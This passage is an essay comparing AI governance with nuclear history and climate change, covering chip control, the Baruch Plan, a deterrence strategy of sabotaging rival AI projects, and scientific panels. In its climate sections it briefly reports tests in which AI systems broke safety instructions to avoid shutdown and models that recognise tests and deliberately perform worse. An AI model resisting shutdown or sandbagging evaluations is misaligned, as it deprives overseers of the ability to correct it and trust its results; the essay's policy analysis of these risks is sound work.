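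Advanced computer chips are the nearest equivalent to uranium, since developers need enormous numbers of them to train the largest models. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) proposes that governments locate the world's AI chips and monitor them until people can build superintelligence safely. Chips are harder to detect than uranium because they are not radioactive, and controlling them does little about a model that someone has already released or stolen. Control of uranium was also imperfect. By the end of the Second World War, the United States and Britain held about 90 per cent of the world's high-grade ore, but the Soviet Union found uranium in Germany that let it start its first plutonium reactor about a year sooner than it otherwise could have.

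States built the first nuclear weapons, while private companies build most advanced AI. Companies risk losing customers and being sued, but they also compete for profit, so this difference does not clearly make AI safer or more dangerous. But it affects which nuclear policies are worth copying. A treaty restrains companies only if each government enforces it at home, so the rules for nuclear power stations may be more useful than arms treaties. A regulator can require a power station's operator to show that certain risks stay below a fixed level, and the law can make the operator pay for accidents.

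AI development is also harder to verify than nuclear testing. Instruments can detect a nuclear test, but an outsider looking at a data centre cannot tell whether it is training a dangerous model or answering customers' questions. This mainly affects policy, although governments that cannot check on each other also have more reason to race. Researchers disagree about how serious the problem is. *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research* (Hatz, 2025) cites a study of nuclear arms control by Baker, who thinks governments could make verification manageable if they focused on chips and developed inspection methods early.

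Zaidi and Dafoe think accidents with nuclear weapons are probably easier to prevent than accidents with AI, because a bomb is not an intelligent system that adapts to its surroundings.

Finally, AI has not caused a disaster comparable to the bombing of Hiroshima. The bomb dropped there on 6 August 1945 had killed about 140,000 people within five months, and it showed what nuclear weapons do to cities. The lack of a similar event weakens the evidence that AI is dangerous, because its power to destroy on that scale is still a prediction. It does not prove that AI is safe, since the bomb was just as dangerous the day before it was dropped. It also makes strict policies harder to adopt, because governments rarely accept major sacrifices to prevent a harm that nobody has seen. Even after Hiroshima, though, governments could not agree on what to do about nuclear weapons.

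### What researchers take from the comparison

Sophia Hatz, a peace researcher at Uppsala University, wanted to know what people who study AI policy had learned from nuclear history. She searched two academic databases, an archive of preprints and the web for work in English, and then followed up the references. She left out works that discussed the comparison without examining a nuclear case or theory closely enough, and works that made no recommendations. The 43 that remained deal with four problem areas:

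- how scientists and governments handled nuclear technology in its uncertain early years
- international security, including arms races and deterrence
- international institutions and agreements
- safety regulation within a single country

Hatz finds that the comparison can be useful even where the two technologies differ. For example, researchers adapt concepts from nuclear strategy to AI. Stafford and colleagues combined a model of an arms race with a model of companies racing for a patent. They found that spending on safety can increase overall risk if it encourages developers to release less mature systems sooner. They also found that races between closely matched rivals are especially dangerous.

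Researchers also look to nuclear history for warnings, since it is useful to know which nuclear policies would fail for AI. In 2023 OpenAI's leaders proposed an international body for AI similar to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. Most studies that consider this idea stress its limits. The IAEA has had trouble enforcing its rules, software is harder to monitor than uranium, and AI may change faster than a large institution can respond.

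The comparison also makes bold proposals easier to discuss. In 1946 the American government offered to hand its most powerful weapon to an international authority, so a similar proposal for AI is hard to call unthinkable.

Hatz's method favours her conclusion. People who think the comparison is useless are unlikely to study nuclear history to learn about AI, and she excluded critics who dismissed the comparison without studying that history. Her review is good evidence of how researchers use nuclear history, but it does not test whether the policies they draw from it would work.

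### Szilard's attempts at secrecy

Szilard thought of the nuclear chain reaction in London in 1933, soon after the physicist Ernest Rutherford had dismissed large-scale atomic power as "moonshine". Szilard realised that a chain reaction might make a bomb possible and feared that Germany would build one. In 1934 he applied for a patent. According to Restricted Data, a blog on the history of nuclear secrecy, the British Patent Office accepted it in 1936 but withheld it from publication at his request until September 1949.

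In research for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI, formerly the Singularity Institute), Katja Grace investigated whether Szilard's efforts had reduced the danger. MIRI's *New report* (2015) summarises her conclusions and says that nobody had independently checked them. She could not tell whether Szilard meant the patent to hide the idea or to bring it to the military's attention, but she thought it did neither. The Soviet physicist Lev Landau had the same idea on his own in 1934.

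In December 1938 the German chemist Otto Hahn discovered that uranium atoms could split, and he published the result almost immediately. Szilard saw that this might provide the chain reaction he had imagined. He planned to ask Enrico Fermi in New York and Frédéric Joliot-Curie in Paris to keep quiet about it, but a bad cold delayed him. Fermi, Joliot-Curie and Robert Oppenheimer all thought of the possibility within about a week.

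According to OSTI's *Leo Szilard*, an American government history, experiments in New York and Paris had confirmed by March 1939 that uranium released about two neutrons for each one it absorbed, which made a chain reaction look feasible. Szilard and fellow physicist Edward Teller wanted to keep this secret. Fermi wanted to publish but accepted the majority's decision. Joliot-Curie refused to cooperate, and his team published its results in Nature in March and April. On 29 April The New York Times discussed the possibility of huge nuclear explosions, and the same day German officials held a secret meeting about fission. Grace concludes that Joliot-Curie's publication caused several powers to start nuclear programmes.

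Szilard had more success later, when he persuaded Fermi not to publish measurements showing that graphite would work in a reactor. German scientists had measured graphite incorrectly, so they relied on heavy water from Norway, and the Allies repeatedly sabotaged the supply. In 1940 Szilard also persuaded the physicist Louis Turner to delay a paper on how to make plutonium for a bomb.

It is hard to know how much the secrecy helped. Soviet scientists published accurate measurements of graphite in 1940, and the Germans apparently did not notice. Secrecy also gave information away, because Soviet scientists guessed that the Americans were building a bomb when well-known physicists stopped publishing. Grace thinks Szilard probably slowed the German project, but that the delay may have made little difference because the project fell far behind for other reasons.

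Keeping the chain reaction secret required everyone who knew about it to agree. Suppose 20 research teams make the same dangerous discovery, and each independently has a 95 per cent chance of keeping it secret. The chance that all of them will is 0.95²⁰, or about 36 per cent. The least worried team therefore tends to decide for everyone. Ord recommends taking a vote, as Szilard, Teller and Fermi did, but a vote works only if everyone agrees to abide by it. This is a serious problem for AI because many companies and universities study it and publish a great deal about it.

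### Why safety work cannot wait

Spies learned much of what the scientists kept unpublished. In September 1941 a British official sent the Soviet Union a summary of Britain's main report on the bomb, at about the time American scientists first learned the report's contents. By 1944 the head of the Soviet programme had about 3,000 pages of recent documents to review. Ord reports that the spying is often thought to have saved the Soviet Union one or two years.

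Ord uses this history to criticise a proposal to make AI systems more powerful first and work on safety just before they reach general intelligence. The plan works only if the leading developer is far enough ahead to stop and do that work. Ord estimates that even with security as good as at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the bomb, important ideas would leak within two months to two years. Rivals would then be so close behind that the leader would have almost no time for safety work. He concludes that safety research has to happen alongside research that makes AI more capable.

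One objection is that a leaked idea still has to be turned into a working product. The Soviet Union had excellent spies, but it also needed uranium and factories, so it tested its first bomb four years after the United States. Someone who steals an idea about AI may similarly lack the chips to use it. But stealing a finished model avoids the cost of training it, so an AI developer could lose its lead much faster than the United States did.

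A developer may also refuse to stop because it wrongly believes that a rival is close. In 1943 American scientists began theoretical work on radioactive poisons, partly because they feared that Germany had built a working reactor years earlier, though it never built one. Ord's advice is therefore sound even if developers keep their secrets well, though some safety problems may become clear only when researchers have more advanced systems to study.

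### The failure of the Baruch Plan

In March 1946 a group of experts advising the American government, including Oppenheimer, completed a plan for international control of nuclear technology. They did not believe inspections would be enough, so they proposed an Atomic Development Authority, part of the United Nations, that would own the world's uranium and carry out all dangerous nuclear work itself. Countries could still run power stations. The authority would spread its own plants among many countries, so that no country would have all of them if the agreement collapsed. The United States would give up its bombs in stages.

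President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the American proposal, largely because conservatives in Congress trusted him. Baruch revised it to punish violators swiftly, possibly with a nuclear attack, and to stop members of the UN Security Council from vetoing the punishment. He also wanted to begin with a survey of Soviet resources, before the Americans revealed anything comparable. Henry Wallace, the Secretary of Commerce, objected that the Soviet Union's only two bargaining advantages were American ignorance of its uranium supplies and of its scientific progress, and that Baruch was asking it to give up both before the Americans decided whether to continue negotiating.

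A few days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed almost the opposite. Countries would ban nuclear weapons, which only the United States then had, and destroy them within three months. Each country would punish its own violators, and the veto would remain. In December ten countries voted for Baruch's plan, while the Soviet Union and Poland abstained, in effect vetoing it. The Soviet Union tested a bomb in August 1949. The number of nuclear weapons grew from fewer than 20 in 1947 to more than 10,000 by 1959.

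Zaidi and Dafoe think that better diplomacy by Baruch would probably not have saved the plan. Any order of steps would have given one side an early advantage. Inspections thorough enough to reassure the Americans would also have exposed Soviet military secrets. Neither government wanted an agreement badly enough. Many American officials expected to keep their monopoly for years. They joked that the Russians could not deliver a bomb in a suitcase because they did not know how to make a suitcase. Stalin was determined to have his own bomb, and Gromyko said decades later that Stalin would never have given it up.

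An agreement on AI would face similar difficulties. A government that let foreign inspectors into its data centres might expose military and commercial secrets, and one that stopped training first might fall behind if its rival cheated. Zaidi and Dafoe warn that the Baruch Plan is a single case, and they think today's great powers know more about each other than the United States and the Soviet Union did, and that their interests are less directly opposed. The wider record is still discouraging, because *International governance of advancing artificial intelligence* finds no clear example of major powers restricting the development of a powerful military technology that had no ready substitute.

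Governments later agreed to limit the spread of nuclear weapons. Hatz cites Boudreaux and colleagues' view that the Non-Proliferation Treaty became possible only once the superpowers could destroy each other and both wanted to keep the weapons from other countries. If that is right, an AI treaty may have to wait until the leading powers feel equally vulnerable, by which time AI might already be very dangerous.

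### Could a bomb ignite the atmosphere?

In the summer of 1942, Teller noticed that a nuclear explosion would produce heat unlike any before on Earth. He wondered whether it might start a fusion reaction in the air or the oceans that would spread around the world. Oppenheimer told his superior, Arthur Compton, who later recalled thinking that it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to take such a risk. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) reports that Compton set the highest acceptable risk at three in a million. It dates the fear to after Germany's defeat, but Compton's remark about the Nazis fits Ord's date of 1942 better.

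Physicists could answer Teller's question without setting off a bomb. Such a reaction spreads only if it releases energy faster than the hot gas loses it, and the physicists knew enough about both processes to compare them. Teller had deliberately made very cautious assumptions. Further calculations convinced him and his colleagues that the reaction would die out.

Ord is glad that they checked but thinks they should have done more. Wartime secrecy prevented any outside review, and the scientists had strong reasons to want the bomb to be safe to test. He suggests that one team should have analysed the problem independently and another should have looked for the best arguments against going ahead. He also points to the Castle Bravo test, where the scientists wrongly assumed that one form of lithium in the bomb would contribute nothing to the explosion.

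A mistake like that can matter more than the calculated risk. Suppose scientists put the risk of igniting the atmosphere at three in a million, but there is a 1 per cent chance that their calculation is badly wrong, and if it is, the true risk is 1 per cent. The possible mistake adds a risk of 0.01 × 0.01, or 100 in a million, which is more than thirty times Compton's limit.

Compton's limit also applied only to the American project. Albert Speer, the German armaments minister, recalled that the physicist Werner Heisenberg never gave him a definite answer on whether a nuclear reaction could run out of control. Hitler disliked the idea, but he sometimes joked that scientists might one day set the globe on fire.

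AI researchers have no theory that would let them do a calculation like the one about the atmosphere. They cannot work out from a model's size and planned training how likely it is to seek power or resist correction. They can test existing models, but a more capable model may behave differently. Hendrycks and colleagues want people to keep the risk of losing control of AI close to Compton's limit. That is a sensible aim when the possible loss is human extinction, but nobody could currently show that an advanced AI project met it.

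The lack of a theory does not show that the danger is small. If Teller had been unable to do the calculation, he would have had more reason to worry. But without a theory, people who call the danger large are relying on judgement, and other well-informed people may judge differently. Nuclear physics cannot give the chance of a nuclear war either, because that depends on what governments do.

### Deterring rivals by threatening sabotage

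During the Cold War, each superpower could destroy the other even after suffering a nuclear attack, so neither could gain by attacking first. Strategists call this mutual assured destruction. Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, adapted the idea to AI with Eric Schmidt, a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI. They call their version Mutual Assured AI Malfunction.

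Suppose one country tries to build superintelligence to dominate the others. If it succeeds, its rivals will be at its mercy, and if it loses control of the machine, everyone will be in danger. Hendrycks and colleagues therefore expect the rivals to sabotage the project before it is finished. If every government knows this, none will think the attempt worthwhile.

Sabotage could escalate. A government might begin by spying on a project and then secretly corrupt its data or damage its chips. If that failed, it could openly launch cyberattacks on a data centre's power supply or cooling system, and eventually bomb the data centre. Hendrycks and colleagues doubt that a country could protect a data centre by building it underground. They say this might take three to five times as long as ordinary construction and raise the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and that the project would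 still be vulnerable to hackers and disloyal staff.

Hendrycks and colleagues think this form of deterrence already exists but needs careful maintenance. They say governments should make clear how they would respond to a threatening project, build data centres far from cities and allow inspections, so that nobody attacks a centre that only runs ordinary services. AI systems might eventually carry out some inspections without revealing a country's secrets. Hendrycks and colleagues hope the standoff will delay superintelligence while governments develop better ways to check on one another, but they do not expect it to last for decades.

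The most important objection is that mutual assured destruction discourages governments from attacking first, whereas the AI version of deterrence depends on their willingness to do so. A government that thinks its rival is about to succeed has a reason to attack quickly, even if its information is poor. Hatz describes a different proposal by Baum and colleagues, in which countries would threaten to retaliate against anyone who attacked their essential AI infrastructure. Under that policy, sabotage could easily start a war.

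It is also hard to say what would justify an attack. A nuclear strike is unmistakable, but progress towards superintelligence is gradual, and the same chips can serve many purposes. Inspections would help, but governments would first have to solve the problem they failed to solve in 1946. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend secret sabotage partly because victims may mistake it for an ordinary technical failure, but a government that does not know it has been attacked has no reason to be deterred. A government might also wrongly blame an ordinary failure on its rival and retaliate.

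Nuclear history also gives some reason to doubt that governments would carry out the threat. The Allies sabotaged Germany's supply of heavy water, but they were already at war. The United States did not attack the Soviet nuclear programme before 1949, even though it was the only country with nuclear weapons. Hendrycks and colleagues themselves note that American leaders seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s. The leaders decided against it, and China tested a bomb in 1964.

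Finally, sabotage may only delay a project. Developers can keep copies of their models in several places, and if they learn to train powerful systems with fewer chips, their rivals will have more targets to find. A delay could still help if governments used it to reach an agreement. Overall, Hendrycks and colleagues argue more convincingly that a race for superintelligence could lead to attacks than that the threat of attacks would keep the peace.

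### How governments use the comparison

RAND, an American research organisation, has compared AI with nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering. It warns that people already use such comparisons to justify particular ways of governing AI. Nuclear history is especially easy to use in this way because it includes both an arms race and attempts to end it.

The US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, has recommended a new Manhattan Project to build advanced AI before China does. The original project is a poor model in at least one respect, because it began in secret and Germany did not know enough about it to respond. Hendrycks and colleagues argue that China could easily observe a similar AI project by satellite and would not wait for it to succeed. Other governments have relied much less on nuclear precedents. The European Union based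 its AI Act partly on product safety law, which suits the many ordinary uses of AI better than arms control does.

In September 2026 the United States and China announced talks on AI. The failure of the Baruch Plan suggests that they should avoid any agreement that requires one side to reveal its secrets first or permanently preserves one side's lead. Hatz also cites Ding's study of American cooperation on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. Ding found that countries could share simple safety methods fairly easily, but that more complex ones required much closer technical cooperation and more trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. The two governments may therefore find it easier to warn each other about accidents than to inspect each other's most advanced AI systems.

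## How far is AI like climate change?

Unlike the harm from nuclear weapons, global warming is a side effect of things people want, and harm from AI could arise in the same way. People who worry about AI often point to the history of climate science because scientists identified the danger of warming long before they could measure it.

### From a disputed calculation to a consensus

Carbon dioxide lets sunlight through but absorbs some of the heat the Earth's surface gives off. In 1896 the Swedish scientist Svante Arrhenius calculated that doubling the carbon dioxide in the atmosphere would warm the planet by 5 or 6 degrees Celsius. According to the American Institute of Physics history *The Carbon Dioxide Greenhouse Effect* (2026), scientists at the time mainly wanted to know whether a lower level of the gas could explain the ice ages. Arrhenius saw that industry might someday warm the climate,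 but he expected this to take at least centuries and did not think it would be bad.

In 1900 another Swede, Knut Ångström, published an experiment that seemed to prove him wrong. Ångström's assistant sent infrared radiation, which carries heat, through a tube of carbon dioxide and then removed about a third of the gas. The remaining gas absorbed nearly as much radiation as before. This suggested that the carbon dioxide already in the atmosphere absorbed all the radiation it could, so adding more would make almost no difference.

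Both men relied on what Nielsen calls toy models, which leave out most of the real system. Ångström mistakenly treated the atmosphere as a single layer. Heat passes upwards from one layer to the next until the air is thin enough for it to escape into space. Extra carbon dioxide raises the height at which heat escapes. The air higher up is colder and gives off less heat, so the Earth receives more energy than it loses until it has warmed up. This happens even if the air near the ground already absorbs all the heat it can.

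Most scientists dismissed Arrhenius's idea for decades. In 1938 the English engineer Guy Callendar argued that carbon dioxide was increasing and already raising temperatures, but most scientists found that implausible too. Physics Today's *The Discovery of the Risk of Global Warming* (1997) concludes that people learned almost nothing of value about the subject for more than half a century after 1896. Progress resumed in the 1950s, largely because some scientists with older interests happened to have new techniques.

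In 1958 the American chemist Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on Mauna Loa, a Hawaiian volcano far from any large city. He found about 315 parts per million. The figure rose every year and is now above 425. In 1965 President Johnson's scientific advisers reported that about half the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels was staying in the atmosphere. As Rahmstorf (2015) explains, this showed that the Earth was absorbing the gas overall, so natural processes could not be causing the increase. But without better models and more powerful computers, the advisers could not predict how much warming would follow.

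In 1979 President Carter's science adviser asked the National Academy of Sciences to assess whether carbon dioxide would warm the climate. A group led by the meteorologist Jule Charney compared the available computer models and estimated that doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 3 degrees Celsius, give or take 1.5. Verner Suomi, who chaired the board responsible for the study, wrote in the foreword to the National Research Council report that the oceans would probably delay any visible change, and warned that "a wait-and-see policy may mean waiting until it is too late".

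Most of the uncertainty came from feedbacks. Doubling carbon dioxide would by itself cause only about 1.2 degrees of warming, but warmer air holds more water vapour, which traps more heat, and clouds may change as well. If each degree of warming causes a further *f* degrees through feedbacks, the total is 1.2 ÷ (1 − *f*) degrees. That is 2.4 degrees if *f* is 0.5, 3 degrees if it is 0.6 and 4 degrees if it is 0.7. Estimates of total warming therefore varied widely even when scientists disagreed only slightly about clouds.

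In 2013 the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), which assesses climate research for the world's governments, still gave a likely range of 1.5 to 4.5 degrees. It narrowed this to between 2.5 and 4 degrees in its latest assessment, using studies of clouds, ancient climates and the warming so far. The best estimate was still 3 degrees. The IPCC also gave a more cautious range of 2 to 5 degrees, which is as wide as Charney's was 42 years earlier.

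Scientists therefore knew which way the temperature would go decades before they knew how far or how fast. Arrhenius proposed in 1896 that adding carbon dioxide to the air would warm the planet, and the evidence for this was strong by the 1970s. The pace is still uncertain, partly because it depends on how much fossil fuel people burn. But even the lowest figure in Charney's range meant substantial warming. Governments could be confident that cutting emissions would reduce the danger without knowing exactly how great it was.

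### Is AI risk at the same early stage?

Nielsen thinks research on the dangers of superintelligence is still at the toy-model stage. He thinks well-informed people disagree about it partly because some need much more evidence than others to be convinced by a simple model. A careful outsider in 1900 would have found it similarly hard to choose between Arrhenius and Ångström, and might well have sided with Ångström because he had done an experiment.

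This is a good reason not to treat disagreement among experts as proof that AI is safe, but it is no reason to think AI is dangerous, because many early warnings turn out to be wrong. Nielsen acknowledges that people who dismiss the danger often have in mind the panics over overpopulation and the Y2K bug, a fault that many people feared would cripple computers on 1 January 2000. Climate change is famous because the warning was right, so using it to show how early warnings usually turn out means choosing a case after seeing the result.

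Uncertainty about AI also differs from uncertainty about the climate. Charney's group disagreed about how much warming to expect, but its range did not include zero. Estimates of the chance of an AI catastrophe run from almost nothing to near certainty, and some people expect AI to make the world safer overall, so even the direction of its effect is in dispute.

Some of the evidence about AI now goes beyond toy models. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) describes laboratory tests in which AI systems broke their safety instructions to avoid being shut down. These tests are more like Ångström's experiment than Keeling's measurements, because they show what happens in an artificial setting. Ångström's main mistake was generalizing from a tube to the whole atmosphere. Researchers could make a similar mistake about AI in either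 direction, since a system that resists shutdown in a test might never have the chance elsewhere, and one that behaves well in a test might behave worse outside it.

AI researchers have nothing like Keeling's record, which scientists on Mauna Loa still extend in the same unit he used. There are many tests of AI ability, and scores have risen very quickly. The UN panel reports that the best score on GPQA Diamond, a test of advanced scientific reasoning, rose from 36 per cent in 2023 to about 95 per cent. But once the best models all get nearly everything right, researchers can no longer use the test to compare them and need a harder one with a different scale.

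Even a permanent scale of AI ability would not measure danger. Physicists can calculate how much extra heat a given amount of carbon dioxide will trap, but the harm from a given improvement in AI depends on the systems' goals, the people who use them and the defences in place.

AI may also have a feedback if better systems speed up the research that produces still better ones, as I. J. Good expected. Scientists have good evidence that *f* is below 1 in the climate formula, which keeps the total finite. No one has comparable evidence about how strong the feedback in AI research would be or how long it would last.

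### Private gain and shared harm

AI resembles climate change much more in its economics than in its science. In both cases, one person can gain from something that harms many others. Economists call such harm an externality, and Dafoe (2022) thinks much of AI governance consists of adapting institutions to AI's externalities.

Suppose a company worth $500 billion can earn $1 billion by releasing a new AI system, but the system has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing $10 trillion of damage. The expected damage is $10 billion, ten times the profit. But the company cannot lose more than it is worth, so its own expected loss is at most $0.5 billion. It would make money on average by releasing the system, even if courts made it pay everything it could.

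This incentive is weaker if the catastrophe would kill everyone. An oil executive could expect to die before the worst effects of warming, but an AI executive might die in a disaster their own company caused. Nielsen notes that even sceptics who hope to grow rich from AI have much more to gain from staying alive. But self-interest will restrain people only if they believe in the danger. Even executives who do may continue if they expect a less careful rival to take their company's place.

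Restraint by a single country or company may also achieve less with AI than with climate change. A country responsible for a tenth of the world's emissions can cut the total by about a tenth if it stops emitting. If one of five leading AI companies stops, the other four may build the same dangerous system only slightly later. But an agreement on AI would need far fewer participants. The UN panel reports that the United States has 75 per cent of the computing power in the 500 largest known AI clusters, and China another 15 per cent. Together, the two countries produce less than half of the world's carbon dioxide emissions.

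Benefits come first in both cases. Fossil fuels gave people heat, light and transport long before anyone could detect the warming. Nielsen expects AI to bring new medicines and materials before it causes a catastrophe, so people who warn about it are "mostly going to keep seeming wrong" for some time. More than a billion people already use conversational AI every week, according to the UN panel. They would have something to lose from strict limits.

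Countries can now replace much of the fossil fuel they burn with wind and solar power. AI systems built for one task may similarly be a partial substitute for more general ones. The UN panel's main example of AI's value to science is AlphaFold, which has predicted the structures of more than 200 million proteins. AlphaFold cannot run a company or attack a computer network, so limiting the most general systems need not end benefits of this kind.

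Companies also have reason to cast doubt on the danger. *Lessons for Artificial Intelligence from Other Global Risks*, the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's summary of a 2022 book chapter by Seth Baum and three co-authors, suggests that AI companies could play down the risks of AI as the fossil fuel industry tried to play down global warming. So far the AI industry is divided. Unlike the oil companies, the heads of three leading AI companies joined in a public warning, signing the 2023 statement about the risk of extinction.

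A company can admit that AI is dangerous in general while playing down the danger of its own product. The UN panel found that developers largely design the safety tests for their own systems and choose most of the data that governments see. Oil companies had no such control over the evidence, because anyone with the right instrument could measure the air.

### Where the comparison fails

Climate scientists can test their models against the past, and several models from the 1970s predicted the later warming fairly well. Nielsen thinks superintelligence will be harder to predict, even with better research, because a system far more intelligent than people might do something decisive that they could not foresee.

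Some predictions are still possible. A weak chess player cannot predict a champion's moves, but can confidently predict that the champion will win. Climate forecasts also depend on human decisions, so the IPCC calculates warming for several possible levels of future emissions. But only people make decisions about the climate, while AI systems might make decisions of their own.

Carbon dioxide also behaves the same way whether or not anyone is measuring it. The UN panel warns that some AI models may recognise a test and deliberately perform worse on it, either because they were instructed to or by their own choice. A reassuring test result is therefore much weaker evidence than a thermometer reading. Researchers are trying to address this by studying what happens inside the models, but outsiders can do so only if companies give them access.

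AI can change much faster than the climate. During the 42 years it took scientists to narrow Charney's range, the planet warmed by less than 1 degree. In about three years, AI models went from failing most of GPQA Diamond to answering nearly all of it correctly. The UN panel calls the result an evidence dilemma, because governments must either act on weak evidence or wait for better evidence that may arrive too late. Suomi gave a similar warning in 1979, when he worried that the oceans would hide warming that had already become unavoidable. Nielsen fears that dangerous AI abilities could likewise build up unnoticed while companies release useful and well-behaved products.

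Finally, a climate policy is worth having even if it only partly succeeds, because every tenth of a degree of warming it prevents reduces the harm. Partial success also helps against AI catastrophes that build up from many smaller harms, so the comparison suits those best. It poorly fits a sudden and permanent loss of control, because a measure that nearly prevented one might be worth very little.

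### Does concern about AI lack the evidence?

A sceptic can argue that the comparison with climate change makes AI risk look better established than it is. When governments agreed the first climate treaty in 1992, they had decades of measurements and well-tested physics. On this view, AI researchers have neither a measured cause nor a tested model of how it would lead to catastrophe.

Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, compare doubts about AI risk with other kinds of scepticism in science. They distinguish deniers, who dismiss the danger, from sceptics, who accept that there is some danger but doubt its extent and want more research. The distinction is useful, but they classify objections by the type of mistake each involves, and so assume from the start that the objections are mistaken. People who deny climate change today reject an enormous amount of evidence.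 Someone who doubted Arrhenius's prediction of warming in 1900 was wrong but not unreasonable, and a person who doubts that AI could destroy civilisation is more like that earlier doubter than like a climate change denier today.

People who worry about AI can reply that someone had to collect the evidence about the climate. Keeling's record exists because he had a good enough instrument and kept measuring for decades. If such measurements had begun in 1908, scientists might have settled the argument between Arrhenius and Ångström a generation earlier. Evidence about AI may likewise be lacking because too few people have looked for it, or because companies have kept it to themselves.

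This reply is a convincing case for research and for making companies disclose what they know. It is a weaker case for expensive restrictions, because the sceptic can agree to pay for better measurements and still want to see the results before accepting restrictions. Whether governments can safely wait depends on how much they would lose by acting too late, which the history of climate science cannot show.

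The sceptic's account of climate policy is also slightly too simple. Governments agreed the treaty in 1992, before the evidence was complete. The IPCC did not report a discernible human influence on the climate until 1995. However, the treaty set no binding limits on emissions, and annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels have risen by more than half since 1990. Strong evidence may be necessary for strict policies, but it has not been enough to produce them.

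### Lessons from other global risks

Baum and his co-authors compared AI with biotechnology, nuclear weapons, global warming and asteroids. They drew four general lessons, which GCRI summarises:

- A risk can be extremely severe and still fail to make people act.
- People's incentives, culture and intellectual outlook affect how they see a risk, perhaps most of all when its size is uncertain.
- Efforts to reduce a risk often succeed only if the people who stand to lose from them lend their support.
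- Wider social and political conditions shape both the risk and what people do about it.

Global warming illustrates all four, but asteroids are a useful contrast. People once laughed at the idea that an asteroid might end civilisation, but Baum and his co-authors say that policy makers learned to take it seriously. That is encouraging for people whose worries about AI have also been laughed at. But astronomers can calculate an asteroid's path, and no industry makes money from asteroid impacts, so governments could pay for telescopes without upsetting anyone. Limits on AI would cost some of the world's richest companies a lot of money.

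The most useful lesson in practice is about people who stand to lose from regulation. Chemical companies came to support international limits on the gases that damage the ozone layer once they could sell substitutes. AI companies might accept safety rules more readily if the rules applied equally to their competitors. The danger is that a government that wants their support will let them write the rules.

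Baum and his co-authors also discuss the 1975 Asilomar conference, where biologists debated how to handle the new technique of combining DNA from different organisms. They use this debate and more recent disputes over research that makes viruses more dangerous as a guide to how arguments about AI could develop. Four cases are too few to show which policies work, and the lessons are mostly about why reducing a global risk is hard. Still, the lessons give reason to doubt that better evidence about AI will be enough to change policy.

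### Scientific panels on climate and AI

Two UN agencies set up the IPCC in 1988. Governments nominate scientists, and a bureau that the governments elect chooses the authors. The authors assess published research rather than doing their own, and they may describe the effects of a policy but not recommend one. Government representatives then approve the summary line by line. This approval process is slow and can weaken the wording, but it makes it hard for governments to reject the findings afterwards. The IPCC has completed six assessments, five to nine years apart.

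The *International AI Safety Report* began after a summit in Britain in 2023. Britain's science ministry, DSIT, published the interim edition, the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI*, in 2024. It describes itself as a synthesis of existing research for which the chair, Yoshua Bengio, has ultimate responsibility. More than thirty countries and international organisations have nominated experts to advise him, but these experts do not approve the text line by line as governments do at the IPCC. The first full edition appeared in January 2025 and the second in February 2026. Like the IPCC's assessments, the reports do not recommend particular policies.

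The UN's panel on AI is closer to the IPCC in form. The General Assembly appointed its 40 members in February 2026 for three years, and they serve as individuals rather than as representatives of governments. Their work, like the IPCC's, must be relevant to policy without prescribing it. Euronews' *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (2026) reports that 117 countries voted for the panel and only the United States and Paraguay voted against it. The United States' opposition is a serious weakness because most of the world's AI computing power is there.

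The panel published its preliminary report on 1 July, less than four months after its first meeting, and the full report is due in 2027 (United Nations, 2026). The panel found that a widening gap between what AI can do and how well people can manage the risks "may lead to catastrophic outcomes", but it gave no probability for them. It also found no scientific guarantee that AI agents will follow instructions. It reported that AI is gradually reducing the expertise people need to make biological weapons, but that the extent of the danger remains poorly understood.

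These findings support the claim that nothing guarantees safeguards will keep pace with AI, but they provide nothing like Charney's range. Bengio also co-chairs the UN panel, so agreement between the two AI reports is weaker evidence than agreement between fully independent groups would be. The General Assembly barred the panel from considering military uses of AI, so its report omits an important part of the danger from rivalry between countries.

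If an AI panel took as long as the IPCC, much of its evidence would be out of date by the time it was published. The UN's AI panel therefore plans to publish short briefs between its annual reports. Working quickly has drawbacks. The panel's members had only a few months to examine a huge subject, and they say that none of them necessarily endorses every point. Governments can also more easily ignore a text they never approved.

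### Which danger is more urgent?

In May 2023, shortly after leaving Google, Geoffrey Hinton told Reuters that AI might turn out to be a more urgent danger than climate change, though he did not want to play down climate change. He thought it was clear that people could address climate change by stopping burning carbon, but not at all clear what they should do about AI.

Hinton's contrast does not settle which problem should get more money. A country that builds a wind farm can be fairly sure of reducing emissions, while one that spends the same amount on AI safety may achieve nothing. Because there is no known remedy for the risks of AI, the case for funding research on them is stronger than the case for moving large sums away from a climate solution that works. Prospect's *How dangerous is AI?* (2021) calls information technologies "an even bigger unknown than the climate crisis", but greater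 uncertainty about them does not necessarily make them more dangerous.

The comparison also depends on what "urgent" means. Climate change is more urgent in that it is already killing people through heat and floods, and carbon dioxide emitted today will keep warming the planet for centuries. AI is more urgent if it could cause a catastrophe within a few years that could not be reversed. Someone who thinks advanced AI is many decades away, or that the chance of catastrophe is tiny, can reasonably disagree with Hinton even if they accept everything else he said.

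The historian Michael Bess treats climate change, nuclear weapons, pandemics and AI as four dangers to the whole planet that all require global solutions, and he does not ask people to choose between them. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy go further and argue that AI safety largely does not compete with other priorities, because work on safe machines could help with those problems too. That is too optimistic, because a safe AI system might help engineers design better batteries, but it would not make a government close its coal-fired power stations. The data centres that run it also use a lot of electricity, and the United Nations panel found no standard way of measuring AI's full effect on the environment.

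A better way to compare AI and climate change is by how much good additional effort would do. The world invests roughly two trillion dollars a year in clean energy and a tiny fraction of that in making AI safe. Another billion dollars would hardly change the first figure but greatly increase the second. So even someone who thinks climate change is the greater danger has reason to spend the next billion on AI safety, provided researchers can find useful ways to spend it.

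## Can anyone tell when dangerous AI will arrive?

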